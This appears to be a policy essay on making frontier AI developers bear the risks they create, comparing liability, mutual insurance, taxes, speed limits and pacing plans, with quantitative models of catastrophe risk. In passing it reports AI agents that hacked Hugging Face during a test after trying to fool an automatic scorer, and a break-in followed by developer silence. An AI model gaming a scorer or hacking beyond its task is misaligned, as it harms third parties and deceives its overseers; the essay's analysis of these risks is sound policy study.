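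The government would need estimates of the risk, which Trout would get by surveying experts, including the developers, every year. He would pay them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. Suppose the question is whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. If people predict on average that 10 percent will say yes, and 30 percent do, then "yes" is more common than predicted and the people who said it earn more. In theory, this rewards honesty because people tend to give higher estimates of how common a view is when they hold it themselves.

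Developers would still have a reason to understate the danger, since a low estimate would reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answer when setting that developer's fee and making sure that most respondents are independent. But the method rewards people for revealing what they believe, and their beliefs may be wrong, or only guesses if nobody knows the chance of catastrophe.

Trout would have the government use some of the fees to add to developers' contributions to safety research projects, and add more when several developers fund the same project. Under the formula he recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the total is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16 million, so the government adds $12 million. It adds nothing if one developer gives the full $4 million. The formula encourages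 developers to pay for research that helps everyone, which they would otherwise leave to their competitors.

Trout recognises that the government couldn't pay any claims either if an AI system killed everyone. The fee would still serve its purpose, which is to make the developer careful beforehand. For the largest risks, his insurance is effectively a tax, and he describes it as one.

### What nuclear power suggests

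Nuclear power is the main precedent for this kind of insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of US nuclear plants to buy insurance but limited their liability for an accident, leaving the public to bear any costs above the limit.

A limit on liability can weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose an operator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and the law limits its liability to $10 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, but the operator expects to pay only $10 million. It wouldn't spend $50 million on a safety measure that removed the risk.

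The government also used to charge operators a fee for covering part of the risk. According to Trout, it calculated the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount. A careful operator paid as much as a careless one with a plant of the same size, so the fee gave neither a reason to become safer. Trout's plan could repeat this mistake. One of his sample survey questions is how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. If the fee depended only on the answer to that question, developers could reduce it by training smaller models but not by making large ones safer.

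Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung suggested that the nuclear law might be a good model for AI. Weil disagrees because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe without relying on the operator's fear of paying damages, but nobody knows how to write equivalent rules for a very capable AI system. A limit on liability is easier to defend as a way to compensate victims, since it guarantees them some insured money and a small operator couldn't pay much more anyway. But some frontier developers are worth more than $1 trillion, so a $10 billion limit would excuse them from paying for damage they could afford to cover.

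### An insurer owned by developers

Developers could also insure one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist (2026), proposes a mutual insurer, a company that its policyholders own. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. The three argue that courts are too slow and that most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

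If five developers shared losses equally, a $10 billion accident at one would cost each of them $2 billion. Each would therefore have a reason to inspect the others, and would understand what it saw better than a jury or an ordinary insurer could. The developers might also share warnings they now keep secret.

But the developer that caused the accident would pay $2 billion instead of $10 billion, which would make it less careful unless the insurer charged risky members more. Competitors might also use shared standards to keep new companies out, or agree to standards that were cheap for all of them to meet. The members together still could not pay for a catastrophe.

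Kvist and Dattani also have a business interest in the subject, because they co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers insurance for AI agents. People who sell insurance are likely to see more problems that insurance can solve, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong. A mutual insurer seems most useful for frequent, moderate accidents, because it can learn from the claims and its members can afford to pay them.

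### What the US government has done

The Trump administration at first argued for relying on liability instead of new rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield" (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Bessent also said OpenAI's management was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, and that developers "can slow down any time they want to".

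Refusing to protect developers from lawsuits makes them bear the risk only if existing law makes them liable, which is doubtful when an AI agent acts on its own. The main US law against hacking requires proof of intent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*), and a company that tells an agent to pass a test doesn't necessarily intend the agent to break into another company. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, raised a similar doubt about hacking without human intent (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

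Members of Congress have proposed several ways to close this gap. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act after a Senate hearing on 30 September. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. People who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would also be liable. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

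The part of the bill that covers developers resembles a negligence standard, because it depends on what safeguards are reasonable. In a case like the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents might be able to hack, since it was testing how well they could do so. The dispute would be over whether its sealed-off test environment and its response to earlier warnings were reasonable.

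In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill, the CLAIM Act, that is closer to strict liability. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) adds that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. The draft addresses the externality better because the people who most need a court's help are those who never agreed to a contract with the developer.

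Two other proposals treat AI more like an ordinary product. An earlier bill from Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin would let people harmed by an AI system bring federal product liability claims, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. A draft by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn would combine negligence and strict liability, and stop companies from using contracts to waive people's rights (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). Under any of these proposals, a developer's ability to pay would still limit how much victims could collect.

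Hawley also opposes giving developers an exemption from competition law or a role in writing their own rules. His opposition could make it hard to set up a mutual insurer with the power to enforce standards. At the September hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the safety pledge that developers had just signed at the White House, because they could stop feeling "morally bound" by it (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

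The administration's position has since become less clear. In October, its new AI task force told developers that it would not tolerate late incident reports or failure to take responsibility for incidents. Its head, Jay Clayton, said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he was considering mandatory reporting.

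In November, however, task force officials urged government agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer, to encourage AI companies to report them. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* reports this, citing a Bloomberg story based on one unnamed official. The recommendation seems to concern action by regulators, so private victims could presumably still sue.

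The officials have identified a real problem. Suppose a developer would face a $100 million penalty for an incident whether it reported the incident or was caught hiding it. If the chance of getting caught is 20 percent, hiding the incident costs the developer only $20 million on average. The government could encourage reporting by cutting the penalty for reported incidents to less than $20 million, but developers would then bear much less of the cost of causing them. Or it could keep that penalty at $100 million and charge more than $500 million for hidden incidents it discovers, which would give developers a reason both to report incidents and to prevent them.

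## Would a tax or a limit on speed work better?

Governments can make developers bear the risk they create without waiting for an accident. They could tax risky activities as companies carry them out, or limit how much companies may do and how fast. Economists have compared taxes and limits for decades, mostly as ways to reduce pollution. AI is harder because nobody can measure what the government would want to tax.

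### A tax needs a number

A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. The $25 charge on each ton of soap is an example, and it works because the town can count the tons and every ton does the same damage. A government can count an AI company's chips, electricity or revenue, but two companies could use the same number of chips and create very different risks.

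Experts' estimates of AI's extreme risks can easily differ by a factor of 100, as Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) note in *Robust Technology Regulation*. Suppose an hour on an advanced chip costs $3. If the lower of two such estimates justified a tax of 10 cents an hour, the higher would justify $10. Developers would hardly notice 10 cents, but $10 would more than quadruple the cost of training.

Even a tax that was right on average could charge individual companies the wrong amount. Suppose a careful company and a careless one each use a billion chip-hours a year, with expected harms of $1 billion and $9 billion. A tax of $5 per chip-hour would raise the correct total of $10 billion, but each company would pay $5 billion, which is five times what the careful one should pay and little more than half of what the careless one should. Like the old fee on nuclear plants, the tax would give neither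 company a reason to make its work safer.

Faivre and Cen suggest lower taxes for companies whose models do well on safety tests. This would reward safety if the tests measured it well, but it would also give companies a reason to train models to pass the tests without making them safer. This concern is serious because the attack on Hugging Face grew out of agents' attempts to fool an automatic scorer.

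### What governments could tax instead

Faivre and Cen compare several things a government could measure. In the table, tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

| Tax on | What it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI services, such as a charge per token | Customers' use of models | Misses most training, and large customers could build their own models |
| Purchases of computing power | Training and use | Companies with their own data centers escape unless the tax covers internal use |
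| Electricity and water at data centers | All computing, including work unrelated to AI | The data center's owner gets the bill, not necessarily the developer |
| Unusually high profits | The companies that gain most | A safe company pays as much as a reckless one with the same profits |

They argue that a tax should fall on production when production itself can do irreversible harm. For the risk of losing control of a new model, that means taxing training, because a tax on customers would come too late.

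A developer that pays a tax may pass the cost on to its customers. If a $1 tax raises the price of a $10 service to $10.80, customers bear 80 cents of it. The tax can still be useful, because higher prices discourage use. But Faivre and Cen warn that the burden could fall on poorer customers and small firms that build products on other companies' models. And if customers keep buying at the higher price, the developer can go on training much as before.

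A tax on data centers might also push companies to move to another state or country. A tax on use is harder to escape because it applies wherever the customers are, but it misses the activity that worries people most, which is developing more capable, self-improving AI.

One clear advantage of a tax is that it can pay for oversight. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress gave the US standards agency, NIST, at least $55 million for AI research, with up to $10 million for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A tax of 0.1 percent on $100 billion of computing purchases would raise $100 million, so a tax could be worthwhile even at a rate far too low to slow developers down. It might also be easier to enact than other rules, since the US Senate can pass some tax bills by a simple majority. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that Charles Jones ended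 his paper on safety spending by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI, should fund safety research.

### When the regulator misjudges the cost

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in 1974 when a limit is better than a tax. If regulators knew everything, they could get the same result with either. The results differ when regulators misjudge how much a restriction costs the company.

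Suppose a company can carry out several large training runs a year. The regulator believes that the first would earn $10 billion and each later run $1 billion less than the one before. The company's safety staff can properly check only five runs. Each of those five does $1 billion of expected harm to outsiders, and each further run does $20 billion. Five is therefore the right number. The regulator could get this result by forbidding a sixth run or by taxing each run at $5.5 billion, because it expects the fifth to earn $6 billion and the sixth only $5 billion.

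Now suppose every run earns $3 billion more than the regulator thought. The limit still holds the company to five runs. Under the tax, the company carries out eight, because even the eighth earns $6 billion. The three extra runs earn $21 billion and do $60 billion of expected harm, so the world is $39 billion worse off than under the limit.

The tax would be better if every run did the same $5.5 billion of harm. The company would then be right to carry out eight runs, and limiting it to five would sacrifice $21 billion of profit to prevent $16.5 billion of harm.

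In practice, the regulator might know that the harm will jump but not when. Suppose the jump from $1 billion to $20 billion is equally likely to come after any of the first 19 runs. The expected harm then rises by $1 billion with each run, as fast as the profit falls.

| Harm from each further run | Loss under the tax (8 runs) | Loss under the limit (5 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps after the fifth run | $39 billion | None |
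| Stays the same | None | $4.5 billion |
| Jumps at an unknown point | $2 billion | $2 billion |

When profits and harm change along straight lines, Weitzman's rule gives the average advantage of a tax over a limit:

advantage = σ² × (*C* − *D*) / (2*C*²).

Here *C* is how fast the profit falls with each run, *D* is how fast the harm rises, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about profits. With an error of $3 billion in either direction, σ² is 9. If *C* is 1 and the harm stays the same, so that *D* is 0, the tax is better by $4.5 billion, as in the table. If *D* is also 1, the tax has no advantage.

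Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, points out that uncertainty about the harm doesn't appear in the formula. A company facing a tax considers only its own profits, so a regulator that misjudges the harm gets the wrong number of runs whether it uses a tax or a limit. But this assumes that errors about profits and harm are unrelated. For AI they may well be related, because a surprisingly capable model could be both more profitable and more dangerous. That favors a limit, since a tax would let the company speed up when its models were more dangerous.

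Economists usually prefer a tax to a limit for carbon dioxide because the harm depends on the total that has built up in the air, and one year's emissions add little to it. A limit could work better for AI if a single step in capability made a model able to escape control or design a pathogen. But nobody knows which step that would be, and the last row of the table shows how much this weakens the case for a limit.

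Hill (2024) points out in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty* that Weitzman's rule assumes the regulator can attach probabilities to the possible costs and damages. For AI catastrophes, those probabilities are mostly guesses.

### When time reveals the danger

Regulators also learn. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may prove harmful. In their model, a harmful technology causes a disaster at an unpredictable time, and some industries already using it can't switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability at that point.

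In this model, each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is harmful. Suppose the technology has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, and a harmful technology has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is harmful falls to about 8 percent. It therefore makes sense to adopt the technology first in industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and to add others as confidence grows.

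The table applies their formula to two industries. The new technology already produces 30 percent more than the old one, which improves by 1 percent a year. An industry has an even chance of being stuck with the new technology after a disaster, and people discount the future by 5 percent a year.

| Yearly damage after a disaster | Start if the technology improves by 3% a year | Start if it improves by 4% a year |
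|---|---|---|
| As much as the technology's output | Now | Now |
| Twice its output | In about 8 years | In about 11 years |

The more dangerous industry should wait longer to adopt a technology that improves faster, because the damage the technology could do also grows faster. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a few years of delay give up a smaller share of it. This result depends on the damage being larger than the benefit. If the technology were still worth using after a disaster, faster improvement could be a reason to adopt it sooner.

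Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too quickly, and sometimes in the wrong industries first. For example, AI-made disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a separate tax for each industry could correct this, but a single rate for all industries generally couldn't. If separate taxes are impractical, they suggest banning the technology from the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough.

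This approach makes sense for harms that arise when people use AI. It does less to prevent accidents during development, since a rule on which industries may use a model wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face during a test.

### When only use reveals it

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, even if hardly anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and argues that it doesn't always work. Researchers can test a drug in a laboratory, but they may not be able to find out there how a new social media algorithm changes people's behavior over several years. If people can discover a harm only by using the technology, they learn nothing about it by waiting.

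Suppose an AI system would bring $10 billion of benefits a year if everyone used it, but there is a 35 percent chance that it also does $30 billion of damage a year. Its expected net loss is $500 million a year. In Gans's two-period model, wider use makes a hidden harm more likely to show up. The table applies that model to these numbers, treating each period as a year and ignoring discounting.

| Choice in the first year | Expected result if people can stop using it | Expected result if they can't |
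|---|---|---|
| Use it everywhere | +$6 billion | −$1 billion |
| Use it in half of all cases | +$2.75 billion | +$1 billion |
| Wait, with a laboratory that finds half of real harms | +$3 billion | +$3 billion |
| Wait and learn nothing | $0 | $0 |

If people can stop using the system, using it everywhere is best, because a year of experience shows whether it is harmful. If they can't stop, using it everywhere is the worst choice and testing it in a good laboratory is the best. Without such a laboratory, a limited trial is better than either extreme.

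The two papers therefore disagree mostly about how people learn what AI does and whether they can stop using it. Both discuss AI in schools, which Gans uses as an example of where a laboratory would miss the long-term effects. Acemoglu and Lensman suspect that schools could never get rid of AI even if it harmed students' learning. Both may be right, in which case schools should try AI in some classrooms first.

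Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation and lost jobs. His argument for faster adoption doesn't apply to human extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. People could still learn from smaller accidents with the same cause, but a company can do that in a restricted trial, without giving the system to everyone.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo study a company that knows more than its regulator and accepts more risk than the public would. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly how much risk it will accept, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst-case result. They find that the regulator should charge no tax up to a limit and allow nothing beyond it. The regulator should raise the limit if its confidence in the technology grows and lower it if its confidence falls. They call this an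 adaptive sandbox.

The limit protects the public from "weak optimism". Suppose that expanding a technology would earn the company $10 billion if it is safe and cost the company $40 billion if it is dangerous. The public would also gain $10 billion if it is safe, but would lose $190 billion if it is dangerous. The company should expand if it thinks the chance of danger is below 20 percent, while the public would want it to expand only below 5 percent. If the company starts at 18 percent and three years without an accident bring its estimate down to 15, 12 and then 10 percent, it will expand every year. Even if its estimates are reasonable, each expansion is a bad bet for the public because the estimated chance of danger is still above 5 percent.

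OpenAI's Sam Altman has argued that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that a little learning can be worse than none, because it can give a company just enough confidence to continue.

Without a tax below the limit, a company that accepts more risk than the public will stop early only if it has learned something bad, and in that case the public would want it to stop too. The regulator can therefore treat an early stop as bad news, so the company can't win a looser limit by stalling. If the company were taxed, it might stop just because the tax had made the work unprofitable.

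Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, also account for what can be learned by waiting. In their model, the rule with the best worst-case outcome is a speed limit, which caps how far the technology can grow in each period. The regulator should set the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and knew only what it knows now. The public then does at least as well as it would under such direct control, and may do better because the company might discover a problem and slow down voluntarily.

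This is the strongest theoretical argument for limiting speed, but it assumes that the company can't reverse an expansion, that it knows at least as much as the regulator, and that it is the only company. With a rival close behind, a developer that discovers a problem might not slow down at all. A rule that does best in the worst case may also slow development too much in ordinary ones. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept that such rules are often a poor guide to policy, but think they are important for risky technologies. That seems right for catastrophes, which people can't undo, but less so for mistakes that a company could fix with an update.

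### Limiting speed when AI does the research

Regulators would need a way to measure speed. Computing power is the obvious choice, because governments can detect and count chips, and cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or using one. It is harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, as Gan notes, and some work is both. If a limit exempted safety research, developers would have a reason to describe as much of their work as possible as safety research.

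In Gan's main scenario, a limit on computing power also slows research less than proportionally, because research speed rises with the square root of the computing power a company devotes to it. Halving the computing power leaves research at 71 percent of its previous speed, and halving the speed requires removing three quarters of the computing power.

Recursive self-improvement makes this much harder. In Gan's scenario, AI gets better at research until the same computing power yields research ten times as fast. To keep research at its original speed, the regulator would have to cut computing power to a hundredth of its original level. A fixed limit on chips would therefore restrict research less every month, even if every company obeyed it.

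The alternative is to limit capability itself, letting a company move to the next level only after it has shown that its current level is safe. This is closer to what Koh and Sanguanmoo describe, but it needs tests that developers can't easily game. A ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe would limit the danger more directly, but somebody would have to estimate that risk every month.

### What current laws charge for

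The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover. California's frontier-model act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois relies on audits.

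None of these laws puts a price on the risk. They are more like a rule that the factory must inspect its tank than a charge on each ton of soap. The EU could fine a company with $50 billion of turnover up to $1.5 billion for failing to assess its risks. But if the company followed the rules, it would owe nothing, even if its models still carried $1.5 billion of expected harm.

They don't cap the risk either. The EU's duty to reduce large-scale risks comes closest, but it sets no maximum chance of catastrophe or maximum speed. The AI Act also requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under supervision. These resemble Koh and Sanguanmoo's proposal in some ways, but joining is voluntary, and companies that stay out face no limit on their speed.

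American taxes and tax proposals have mostly had aims other than AI safety. Virginia's lawmakers approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies' stock to start a public investment fund. The Virginia tax gives companies a reason to save electricity, and Sanders's would share some of the gains from AI with the public, but neither would reward a company for making a model safer.

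These laws are still useful. A regulator needs to know what is going wrong before it can set a tax or move a limit, and incident reports and audits can help show this.

### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Critics worry that regulation would entrench the companies it is supposed to restrain. A $5 million audit would take 0.01 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, but this gives a growing company a reason to stay just below the threshold or split in two. Faivre and Cen argue that a tax is easier on small companies, because they already have accountants and file tax returns.

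A limit on speed might have the opposite effect if it applied only to the most capable models. If the leading company could advance one step a year, and a competitor three steps behind could advance two, the competitor would catch up in three years. But a limit that applied equally to everyone would preserve the leader's position.

Lobbying is a larger danger. A few rich companies have a lot to lose from a strict rule, while the many people it protects are mostly unorganized. Faivre and Cen cite evidence that companies that lobby tend to pay lower tax rates, and they warn that an AI tax could end up with so many exemptions that it protected the leading companies and burdened smaller ones. A limit that changes with the evidence is especially vulnerable because companies can lobby over every revision. Publishing the evidence behind each change would make it harder for lobbyists to influence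 the limit, but developers would object that it revealed their secrets.

### Do regulators know enough?

Regulators know less about AI than developers do, and a mistake could do a lot of harm. Even the prospect of a rule can discourage useful work. Gans cites a study which found that patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after it seemed that product liability law might be extended. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* finds that, in many scenarios, making companies pay after harm occurs is better than restricting them beforehand, provided the defendant can pay.

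*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) treats this lack of knowledge as a reason to have rules that regulators review regularly, rather than no rules. It also warns that companies may find ways around the rules, so governments should prepare for accidents as well as try to prevent them.

Uncertainty about the danger is a bigger problem for a tax than for a limit. To set a tax, the regulator has to put a dollar figure on the danger, and experts' estimates of it vary a hundredfold. A limit requires the regulator to judge whether the evidence is good enough to allow the next step, which is still difficult but doesn't require an exact probability. The regulator can also make the developer produce that evidence, since the developer knows the most and wants to go faster.

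But developers would then have a reason to leave out bad news. A regulator that relied on them to report their own accidents could easily mistake silence, like OpenAI's after the Medicare break-in, for good news and raise the limit.

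## How much delay would buy enough safety?

Whether slowing AI development reduces risk depends on where the danger comes from and on what researchers do with the extra time. Delaying a dangerous system by a year doesn't by itself make it less dangerous when it arrives. It may only mean that people live with the previous system for longer.

### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

A model already in use can do damage on any day, so the danger, called state hazard, adds up over time. Training a more capable model brings a separate danger, called step hazard, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Step hazard depends on how far AI advances, not on how long the advance takes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares state hazard to the cold a climber faces each day high on a mountain, and step hazard to the risk of falling on each stretch climbed.

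The earlier example of ten more generations of AI, each with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, included only step hazard. Suppose there is also a 0.1 percent risk for each month that a model is in use.

| Time taken | Risk from ten advances | Risk from months of use | Total, allowing for compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 10% | 6% | 15% |
| Ten years, no extra safety | 10% | 12% | 20% |
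| Ten years, with safety work that halves every risk | 5% | 6% | 10% |

In this example, slowing down leaves the risk from the advances (step hazard) unchanged and doubles the risk from months of use (state hazard). The slower path is therefore safer only if the extra safety work cuts the risks by more than about 27 percent. A complete pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues because people keep using the current model.

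### Four ways to slow down

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed on 5 August and described four options for pacing, which the group calls tentative.

The simplest option is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, so people could keep using today's models but nobody could train better ones. The AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap. Companies might prepare training data beforehand, and their staff would keep finding cheaper ways to run models.

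The second option sets minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, companies would have to publish nearly everything they did with the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its own models would pay for all of the work and have to share the results with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best code out of experiments they had to publish, which would make the research less relevant to their most dangerous models.

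Under the third option, companies could automate AI research only with models that had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. This would slow development most when AI was improving itself fastest. People who doubt that self-improvement will speed up AI progress much should expect the rule to cause little delay, so some of them might support it.

The fourth option limits the risk directly, and the AI Futures Project thinks it would be best if governments could do it well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, which might have to stay below 1 percent a month. A company with good evidence of safety could then go faster. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. One percent a month is also high compared with US aviation rules, which allow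 a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer to wait until automated AI research passes a danger threshold before encouraging companies to move resources from the riskiest research into safer work. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

### Six halvings

Gan's model quantifies these options for the period from the first AI that can do all of a company's software engineering to an AI that beats top experts at almost every intellectual task. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed. Gan allows another 12 months because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development halted. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China's lag at 13 to 14 months if it couldn't follow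 closely behind US companies.

In the model, the hazard rate is

(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the monthly danger of using the current model, *k* is the danger of each unit of progress, and *v* is the speed of progress. Halving *v* doubles the number of months needed for the same progress, so the total danger from *h* doubles while the total from *k* stays the same. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves both kinds of danger.

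Gan assumes that a company normally uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research, and that each month of this research reduces all later danger by 8.3 percent. Using all of its computing power for safety would multiply the effort by 20 but the speed of learning by only about 2.7, because of diminishing returns. The danger would then halve every 2.9 months.

Now suppose the government caps the hazard rate at 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. If nobody learned anything about safety, the last and most capable model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the cap. At that rate, the chance of a catastrophe in a single month is about 94 percent. The company would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to meet the cap. At 2.9 months per halving, that would take 17.2 months, calculated from unrounded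 figures.

The company has 30 months, so the plan fits. But if safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the same work would take more than 34 months, and no rule could meet both the cap and the deadline. To meet both, research must be at least 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as assumed. The table applies the same formula to other delays.

| Delay allowed | Total time available | Lowest productivity that could be enough (1 = as assumed) |
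|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 0.95 |
| 6 months | 24 months | 0.72 |
| 12 months | 30 months | 0.57 |
| 24 months | 42 months | 0.41 |
| 10 years | 138 months | 0.12 |

The delay in the last row is roughly the same as in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A ten-year delay would be enough even if safety research were only about an eighth as productive as Gan assumes.

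Gan's paper has not been peer reviewed, and he used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the code, though he says he checked all of it. The assumptions deserve more suspicion than the arithmetic behind the 0.57, which is simple enough to check by hand.

### Learning first, then catching up

A company that used all its computing power for safety research would have none left for developing new models, so a productivity of 0.57 is necessary but may not be enough. Gan gets close to 0.57 with a plan he calls learn-then-replay. For a year, the company does only safety research, while its current model is still the least dangerous one in the scenario. Its computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples that year. The company then develops the same models it would have developed at full speed, 12 months late. This would have taken half of its computing power without the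 delay, but now it takes only an eighth, leaving seven eighths for safety research.

The plan keeps the hazard rate under the cap if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. This threshold is higher than 0.57 mainly because the company is still advancing when it reaches the last model. At that point in Gan's scenario, step hazard equals state hazard, so the total hazard is about 115 times the cap instead of 57 times, and the company must halve it one more time. Nobody knows whether any plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

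In the main scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay reduces that risk to 2 percent if research is as productive as assumed, and to 8 percent if research productivity is 0.69. The plan requires one year of delay, and customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have got from AI services over five years.

I find the 13 percent five-year loss misleading, because customers would get nothing for the first 30 months. It looks small only because Gan expects services to grow so fast that the first two years provide about 7 percent of the five-year total. If the full-speed path took 36 months instead of 18, customers would wait four years and lose 43 percent. The 13 percent figure also leaves out patients who might die waiting for a medicine. It is hard to see how a company with no customers would pay for four times as many chips.

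A milder version of the plan gives customers 39 percent of the computing power after 7.5 months of learning. They lose about 4 percent of the value over five years, though half of the value in the first two. This version also leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, but it meets the cap only if safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes.

Some safety gains require no delay. In a companion paper, Gan looks at moving computing power from customers to safety research, with most of the shift early on. This would cut the risk from 75 percent to 51 percent without delaying any advance, but customers would lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. For the same loss of services, the best rule he tested that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

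### Where the 75 percent comes from

The 75 percent risk at full speed is an input to Gan's model rather than a finding. Gan took the figure from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example" and said that the project was highly uncertain about the speed of development and the difficulty of alignment.

The assumed productivity of safety research comes from the same source. The AI Futures Project guessed that capping each company's risk could bring the total down from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan treated this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause and worked out how much a month of safety research would have to achieve to produce it. His model assumes that a pause works, so it can't be evidence that one does. It is useful for working out what else would have to be true if the forecasters were right.

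Other forecasters give much lower numbers. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. When he reruns the model with lower risks, the minimum productivity stays at 0.57 because he lowers the cap by as much as the risks. The next table shows the results of his formula with the cap held at 0.0492 a month.

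| Risk at full speed | Halvings needed for the last model | Months of full safety effort |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5.8 | 17.2 |
| 25% | 3.6 | 10.5 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 1.1 | 3.2 |

At 5 percent, no delay would be needed, because the safety research the company does anyway would keep the hazard rate just under the cap, even at full speed. Someone who accepts the whole model but doubts the 75 percent could therefore reasonably oppose a slowdown, unless they also wanted a stricter cap.

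### If safety research is weak

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Gan therefore compares several rules in three cases, where a month of research achieves as much as he assumes, half as much, or a quarter as much. He adjusts each rule to delay development by a year, except the one that takes computing power only from customers. In every case, he keeps the risk of catastrophe under full-speed development at 75 percent.

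| Rule | Total risk if research is as productive as assumed | Half as productive | A quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16% | 40% | 60% |
| Pause, with the freed computing power used for safety | 20% | 40% | 54% |
| More safety research at customers' expense, no delay | 46% | 60% | 68% |
| Pause, with all computing power used for customers | 63% | 67% | 69% |
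| Cap on monthly risk | 65% | 96% | Over 99% |
| Lag on the models used for research | 68% | 81% | 87% |

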